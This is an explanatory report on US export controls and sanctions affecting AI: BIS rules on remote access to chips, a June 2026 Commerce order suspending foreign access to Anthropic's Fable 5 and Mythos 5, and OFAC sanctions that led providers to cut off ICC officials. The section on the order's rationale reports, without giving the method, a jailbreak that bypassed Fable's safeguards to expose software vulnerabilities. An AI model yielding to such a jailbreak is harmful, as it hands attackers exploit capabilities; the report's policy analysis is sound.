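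A companion foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights made abroad. A British company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in London would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

Neither control took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS replaced it for the time being with a warning, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises. Under the warning, suppliers should treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible weapons or military intelligence work, and foreign companies that trained models which could support such work risked being added to the Entity List. Ordinary commercial rentals appeared to remain legal.

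### The 12 million threshold

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that these companies can use there.

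An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 5 |

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Dividing 12 million TPP by a bit length of 16 gives a theoretical peak of 750,000 trillion operations a second. A training run that achieves 40 per cent of that, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2 Thinking would take over five months, and the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5 would take seven years. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough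 computing power without a licence to train a small model or run a finished one, but not enough to train a current frontier model in any useful time.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. But the two figures measure different things, because the old allowance covered chips that a company bought and the new threshold covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

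BIS reviews applications case by case, and the rule has none of the usual licence exceptions. The rule therefore lets BIS decide which Chinese companies may rent remote access above the threshold, from whom and on what conditions, rather than banning such access.

Section 744.24 does not exempt American cloud companies that run data centres abroad. The threshold of 12 million TPP could affect them more than small operators, because BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. A cloud company with dozens of linked sites could exceed the threshold even if its Chinese customers used only a few chips at each one.

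The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review explains, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could respond by renting computing power in Texas instead of Malaysia, though the US government could then more easily monitor its work or shut it down.

### A Malaysian operator with one Chinese customer

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, runs a data centre with 1,000 H100s. It bought them in 2025 from another Malaysian company, so it has never imported a chip or dealt with an American supplier. Its only Chinese customer, an AI developer in Shanghai, rents 400 of them. Those 400 chips total 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold.

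The developer then asks for another 400 chips, which would bring its total to 12.7 million TPP. The chips would not move, but BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", as though the operator had passed the chips to someone else in Malaysia. The operator would need a US licence before accepting the order. Morrison Foerster explains that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export.

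The operator also has to consider an older control, which dates from November 2023 and requires a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now interprets this phrase to include a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. The two controls can produce different results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s that the Chinese customer rents | Aggregate TPP | Customer's share | Control that applies, on BIS's reading |
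|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | 40% | Neither |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Older control |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Both |
| 5,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 16% | New control |

The operator could not avoid the new threshold by putting the extra 400 chips in a second data centre in Kuala Lumpur and connecting the two, because BIS would count the chips at both sites together even if the link were only digital. Two unconnected sites would each stay below the threshold, but a developer would find it much harder to train one large model across them.

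The developer could not simply rent through an intermediary either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new control also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s and supplies its model to a retailer in Shanghai might therefore create a licence requirement for the Malaysian operator, which would have to know who its customers' customers are.

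BIS also makes suppliers responsible, which puts pressure on operators to check their customers. If the Malaysian company orders new servers, the seller must find out how the company checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the company does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use, so a cautious seller would refuse the order. When a sale does not need a licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

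An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks videos in a social media app or products in an online shop. The Malaysian operator could rent all 800 chips to a Chinese video app for this purpose without a licence under section 744.24, as long as the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, so the exception would not cover a cluster that was also used to train a language model, even at different times of day.

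Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for this period.

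If BIS refuses the licence, the Shanghai developer will have to pay more for computing power or use weaker chips. Haishi Li, an economist whom Pak interviewed, expects the rule to slow Chinese AI companies but benefit Chinese chipmakers, which would have the domestic market to themselves. Triolo told her that developers in China still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic factories have not kept up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027.

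### Country licences and the exemption for American companies

When the Malaysian operator buys additional advanced AI chips, the sale also needs a US licence, whoever the operator's customers are. The November rule requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This includes second-hand H100s bought from another company in Malaysia.

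BIS chose these countries because it believes buyers there are especially likely to divert chips to China. The list can grow without a vote in Congress. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary may add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

The country requirement does not apply to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore bring new chips into Johor without a country licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one and may not get it. A server maker with limited stock has a reason to sell to Microsoft first. Banks may also prefer to finance a data centre whose supply of chips does not depend on BIS's approval.

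This probably shifts new capacity in the five countries towards American owners, who must obey US orders. A Malaysian company could still profit by putting up the building and leasing it to Microsoft.

Several things could weaken the shift. BIS might approve most applications from local companies, and American operators still need licences under section 744.24 to serve large Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, though it's unclear what policy might follow. The available ownership figures all predate the rule, so they cannot yet show its effect.

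US policy towards the United Arab Emirates is similar but favours American companies more explicitly. In July 2026, BIS moved the country into a more favourable export group but kept a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, except for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists these as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 lasts only until 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To remain approved after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or persuade BIS to approve them individually.

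Law firms differ on whether the November rule added to these restrictions. Holland & Knight describes the licence requirement for the Emirates as new, but most other firms and the rule's summary mention only the five countries. The July rule already contained the requirement and the list of approved recipients, so the November rule probably restated them when BIS rewrote the country licensing provisions. If so, the November rule changed little for the Emirates apart from the new control on serving Chinese companies, which applies everywhere outside the United States.

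### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009 that the EAR did not cover sales of computing power and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question, but it has not become law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

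BIS's support for the bill is some evidence that the agency lacked the power, but not proof. An agency may ask for a clearer statute to avoid a lawsuit even when it thinks the existing one is enough, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits.

BIS mainly defends section 744.24 by arguing that it regulates chips, not computing services. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for selling chips to Chinese companies. Export law has long let BIS restrict what buyers do with American technology, for example by forbidding its use in weapons programmes. In January 2026, BIS made checks on remote users a condition of some licences for chips going to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

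This defence is strongest for new shipments. If Nvidia's distributor sends servers to Johor knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, the shipment is an ordinary export for BIS to license, and the rental is the use that makes the export objectionable.

The requirement is harder to defend for chips already in Malaysia. The EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that the chips have a new use when the Shanghai developer starts renting more of them. The operator can reply that its own use has not changed, because it was already renting out computing power. If a court agreed with the operator, BIS would have authority over new chips but not over many of the rentals the rule was meant to stop.

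Contracts that began before the rule are the hardest case for BIS. If the Shanghai developer has rented the same 800 chips since 2025, nothing was shipped in November 2026 and the use of the chips did not change. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing to rent them out after the 90 days. BIS may not need to identify one, because its threat of future export restrictions can deter the operator even without a penalty for the old chips. An operator that expects to replace its hardware every few years cannot easily risk losing access to the next generation.

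BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed about it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

### Whether past rentals were illegal

BIS also maintains that some remote access was already illegal before November 2026. In its view, the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always extended to chips shipped to a third country if a Chinese company bought them, even indirectly, or was their main remote user. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they broke this rule.

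The wording gives BIS some support, since a supplier can send chips to one company "for" another. A data centre built entirely for a single Chinese customer would fit that description fairly well. The test of whether a customer uses more than half of total computing power is more doubtful, because companies would have had to infer an exact percentage from the word "for".

BIS's earlier conduct also counts against its interpretation. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote access, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions suggested that it was allowed. In May 2025, BIS warned about training AI models for Chinese companies in connection with weapons and military intelligence. If the 2023 rule had already covered every data centre whose main user was a Chinese company, BIS would probably have said so then. Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar remote access before the new rule, and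 Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deployments as "contestable".

The dispute matters because export violations can bring fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and a large cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company facing such a fine could argue that it had no fair warning, but it might prefer to settle because BIS also decides on its future licences. The Malaysian operator from the earlier example would be at risk, even with fewer than 758 chips, if the Shanghai developer had been its main user from the start.

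### Checking where chips are

BIS has few ways to verify what operators tell it. Several proposals would make advanced chips report their location. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *d* cannot exceed *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. For a server in Singapore, that range would include Johor but exclude all of China.

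The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it for advanced chips before export. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers track the location of their chips. Smugglers would not install optional software, so the bill's mandatory approach would do more for enforcement. A mandatory system would also need protection against tampering, because a smuggler has physical control of the chip.

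Location verification would help BIS enforce the country licences, since it could detect chips that had left Malaysia for China. It would do little to enforce section 744.24, because chips in Johor would show the same location whether their user was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To enforce that section, BIS depends on operators' customer records, which an intermediary can falsify, and on suppliers' willingness to turn away buyers they do not trust.

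## The June 2026 order to cut foreigners off from two AI models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export law to AI models instead of the chips that run them. It ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most capable models, and within hours Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

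### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

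A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before releasing it and had received the government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Under the EAR, that term covers almost everyone except US citizens and permanent residents, so the order applied to a British tourist in New York and a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil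 penalties. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for Americans too. A single letter to the developer was enough to remove Fable from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The hospital in Frankfurt would have lost the best model available but could have gone back to the one it used the week before.

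Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos, without a licence, to its own foreign staff and to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

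On 30 June, a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions some weeks later, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on adding other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after dropping the licence requirement.

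### A dangerous flaw or a minor one

In his first letter, Lutnick gave only a general reason, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, and did not mention software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to an operating cyber weapon and called the export order a last resort.

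Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company said that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

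These results are the best public evidence on the dispute, although Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. The government has not published results of its own. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from Chinese military intelligence, which could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same purpose. But the tests covered only what this one jailbreak exposed. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, so officials could reasonably worry about what the next jailbreak would expose. Anthropic says that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks.

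The two sides also applied different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts controls on models that give an adversary something new with controls on any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first, narrower standard. A serious argument for the broader standard is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so a government that adopts the broader standard has to explain why it restricted only one company's models. Commerce never explained this, and some observers suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

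The order may have had another reason. Semafor reported that US officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer mentions a related, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Such a concern would fit the letter's language about military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. It would justify removing that partner, but would hardly justify banning every foreigner.

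Anthropic ended the dispute by making concessions. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had called for developers to give early access voluntarily, but the licence requirement ten days later gave Anthropic a strong reason to agree.

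### Two provisions and a missing step

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, the tool BIS had used to stop chip sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal provisions.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user". It can apply to any item subject to the EAR, even one that is on no control list. But the rule covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to the whole world.

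Commerce could defend the order's worldwide scope by citing the risk of diversion. A customer in an allied country might pass the model's answers to a Chinese agency, and Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities or whom they dealt with. But almost any product could be diverted this way, so if this argument were enough, BIS could use a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to control exports to everyone. BIS's earlier letters had usually named particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

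The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

Under both provisions, Commerce can regulate only an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so something has to move across a border or from one person to another. To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule in section 734.13 of the EAR, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code.

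A Fable user types a question and receives an answer. Neither provision says whether this exports the model.

### Weights, answers and access

The legal result depends on what the foreign person receives.

| Event | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian employee of Anthropic in San Francisco works directly with the weights | The model itself | Probably, as a deemed export to Canada |
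| A cloud company copies the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt | The model itself | Yes, in the ordinary sense |
| A user in Frankfurt gets working attack code | Possibly controlled technical information | Arguable, depending on the code |
| A foreign developer collects a huge number of answers to train its own model | Material for imitating the model | Disputed |
| A doctor in Frankfurt gets a summary of a patient's records | Ordinary text | Very unlikely |

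Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to them probably counts as a release. But customers never receive a closed model's weights. A control on weights could stop Anthropic from placing copies in foreign data centres, yet people in Frankfurt could still send questions to a copy in Oregon. Inside the company, the control would mainly affect foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the people needed to repair the safeguards.

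Lutnick's letter restricted "models" and did not mention their weights. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated models as controlled technology. Even the repealed AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only their weights. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in the letter.

The model's answers are a more promising basis for the order. If Fable writes something needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, the answer may be "technology" under the EAR. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. This basis also avoids the dispute over release, because Anthropic plainly sends the answer to the user.

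This theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not mention answers, and that users have at most potential access to answers a model has not yet written. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

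The theory that mere access is enough would cover every user, but it has the least support in existing law. Companies had long read BIS's opinions on cloud computing as also excluding remote use of software from export controls, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology inside it. A Fable user sees even less, because the weights, design and source code stay hidden. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS did not yet have power over remote access.

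Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that the letter was drafted so badly that it might not have restricted ordinary users. If he is right, Anthropic could have left Fable running for the public while it applied for licences to share the weights. But it would have had an hour and a half to reach that conclusion, and its executives would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed.

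### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's strongest argument for controlling access is distillation, in which a foreign company trains its own model on enough of Fable's answers to reproduce some of Fable's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that the technology reaches the foreign developer with or without the weights, and that the law should apply based on that result.

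Harvard Law Review responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make a finished program a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable one.

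The comparison is persuasive for foreigners in the United States, but it does not fully answer Commerce. The exclusion for object code is part of the deemed-export rule, so sending a program abroad can still be an export. Commerce could also reply that distillation is already common, while reverse engineering is slow and difficult. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk users or on customers linked to Chinese developers, not a ban on a doctor who asks ten questions a day.

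A practical defence of the order is that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical questions afterwards (Loveless, 2026, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids would have been well worth two weeks without Fable.

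That is a good argument for giving some agency an emergency power over AI models, but it does not show that Congress has given one to Commerce. A suspension limited to known high-risk users and the disputed cyber abilities would have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that in future BIS could define the abilities that concern it and publish a control under number 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the Commerce Control List. Every developer would then know the rule in advance.

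### The exception for published software

According to the Harvard Law Review, the EAR's exception for published software (section 734.7) might have protected Fable, which was available to hundreds of millions of people.

The exception would create a problem for Commerce in the case of Fable. The access theory assumes that using Fable gives the user the model, since otherwise nothing was exported. But on that assumption, Anthropic had already given the model to the general public, which looks a lot like publication. Commerce could reply that the model was never published, because Anthropic sold access on its own terms and nobody could copy the model or pass it on. That reply would make it harder to maintain that users received the model at all. The problem does not arise for Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

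Sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials", and an Anthropic customer argued in a lawsuit that it covered Fable. No court has ruled on either exception.

### Checks that came too late

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that letters like the June order do not need their formal approval. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

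A month earlier, on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick about this in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with twelve questions and a deadline of 26 June. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether it had followed the process of agency review and public notice that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. Kessler only partly answered that last question in his testimony. He described how BIS handles "is informed" letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on the separate power over emerging technologies, which has its own procedure.

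The members could not suspend the order while they waited. Congress could have overturned it by law, but that would have taken far longer than 18 days and probably needed the president's signature. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. According to National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

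On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It said the order had cut off its developers in Canada and threatened its survival, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block while the case proceeded. Anthropic did not join the suit and continued to negotiate.

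The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so no court has ruled on Commerce's claim that it can control access to a model. The department can make the same claim in a new order, and if it withdraws that order within a few weeks, a court may again have no chance to rule.

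### Allies had no exemption

The order treated the closest American allies the same as China. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the letter contained no exception for it. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, asked President Trump for an exemption and Trump refused, according to Gizmodo.

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Évian, France, three days after the shutdown. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron of France led talks with leaders and technology executives on 17 June about giving "trusted partners" abroad access to the most advanced models. Macron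 also warned that American AI companies would suffer if the US government could switch off their products overnight.

The talks do not seem to have won the allies special treatment. The trusted partners that Lutnick approved nine days later were all American institutions, and foreign users in general got Fable back only when everyone else did. Macron's commercial warning may have mattered more than his request for access. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

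### Control without another letter

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Lutnick approved the list of partners for Mythos. At the government's request, it initially offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The government had issued no public order to OpenAI, but it had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor.

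At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary system of early testing. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that system. No second order of this kind appears to have become public, but BIS does not publish such letters. This one became known because Anthropic announced it and the press obtained a copy.

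Such a threat can work even if the legal theory behind it is weak. A developer that defies an order risks prosecution and losing its other export permissions, while one that obeys and sues may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules. Few developers would take either risk to avoid showing a model to government testers a month early.

The June order also hurt the United States, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had to shut out both. American companies lost a tool they relied on, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to restore access. If developers start checking their users' nationality, the government could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

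## Sanctions that force American providers to drop a customer

Sanctions let the US government cut off one customer without interrupting service to others, whereas Commerce's order against Anthropic's models affected every foreigner at once. The government puts the customer's name on a public list, and any American company that keeps serving that customer breaks the law, even if the government never sent it an order.

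### From a declared emergency to a closed account

Most sanctions rest on IEEPA, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The best-known recent case is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes how those sanctions came about:

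1. President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025. It declared an emergency over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans, or people from allies such as Israel that have not accepted its jurisdiction.
2. Officials chose people who met the order's criteria, and OFAC added them to its Specially Designated Nationals list.
3. Americans and American companies had to freeze the listed people's property and stop providing them with money, goods or services. The same ban covers any organisation in which listed parties together own at least half.

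The provider then checks its customers against the list and closes the accounts that match. It has more to lose by keeping a listed customer than by closing the account. OFAC can fine a company that breaks the ban by mistake up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. Anyone who breaks it wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

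Foreign companies can also be liable if they cause an American to break the ban, for example by sending a payment through a US bank. And the US government can list them for giving a listed person "material, financial, or technological support". A German cloud company that took over a customer Amazon had dropped would have to consider both risks.

OFAC can allow exceptions through licences. A specific licence covers one applicant, while a general licence covers anyone who meets its terms. When OFAC listed the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, and a trial lawyer on 18 August 2026, its *General License No. 12* (2026) gave everyone until 17 September to wind up dealings with them.

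### Evidence and appeals

OFAC can designate a target without a judge's approval or a prior hearing. It needs only "reason to believe" that the target meets the order's criteria, and it can rely on press reports and classified intelligence.

The criteria for listing someone can matter more than the standard of evidence. According to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026), the government listed Akane and the trial lawyer for their direct part in the ICC's efforts to prosecute officials whose governments have not accepted its jurisdiction. People who do that work openly can hardly dispute OFAC's facts.

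A listed person can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the evidence is too weak or that circumstances have changed. OFAC reviews its own earlier decision with no deadline, and the ban stays in force until it rules.

The person can also sue. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act but not sanctions designations, so a court can review whether the evidence supports the listing and whether OFAC explained its decision. However, judges usually defer to the government on national security, and IEEPA lets them read classified evidence that the plaintiff never sees. A foreigner with no property or presence in the United States may also be unable to rely on the Constitution. A business without email or a bank account would probably fail long before it could win its lawsuit.

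### Who disconnected the prosecutor

Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned under the 2025 order, over the court's arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. OFAC announced the listing on 13 February 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025).

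In May, the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). It also reported that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. The reply was compatible with the report, since the court could keep its service while Khan lost his. Microsoft did not say who had disconnected him.

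Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, answered that question before a British parliamentary committee in February 2026. He said that it was "the ICC's decision" and that the court could switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

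Such a warning would make legal sense. The court itself was not yet on the sanctions list, so Microsoft could lawfully keep serving it as long as none of the service went to Khan. ICC staff may well have disabled his account themselves, but if the reporting is right, the whole court would otherwise have lost its email. A provider can therefore truthfully say it has never suspended a customer even when sanctions have led that customer to lose some of its service.

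### From individual judges to the whole court

By October 2026 the government had sanctioned 17 people under the order, including judges and deputy prosecutors. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) describes the effects on two of the judges. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands and began losing services from Amazon and Google, including Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Nicolas Guillou, who is French, cannot use Visa, Mastercard or most digital services, and cannot order anything online if an American intermediary is involved.

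On 9 October 2026 the government listed the ICC itself, which could have cut off every American service the court used. OFAC issued four general licences the same day to prevent that. One permits rent, salaries, contributions from member states and other routine business until 7 April 2027. Another, General License 14, has no end date and permits email, cloud services, data storage, cybersecurity and office software.

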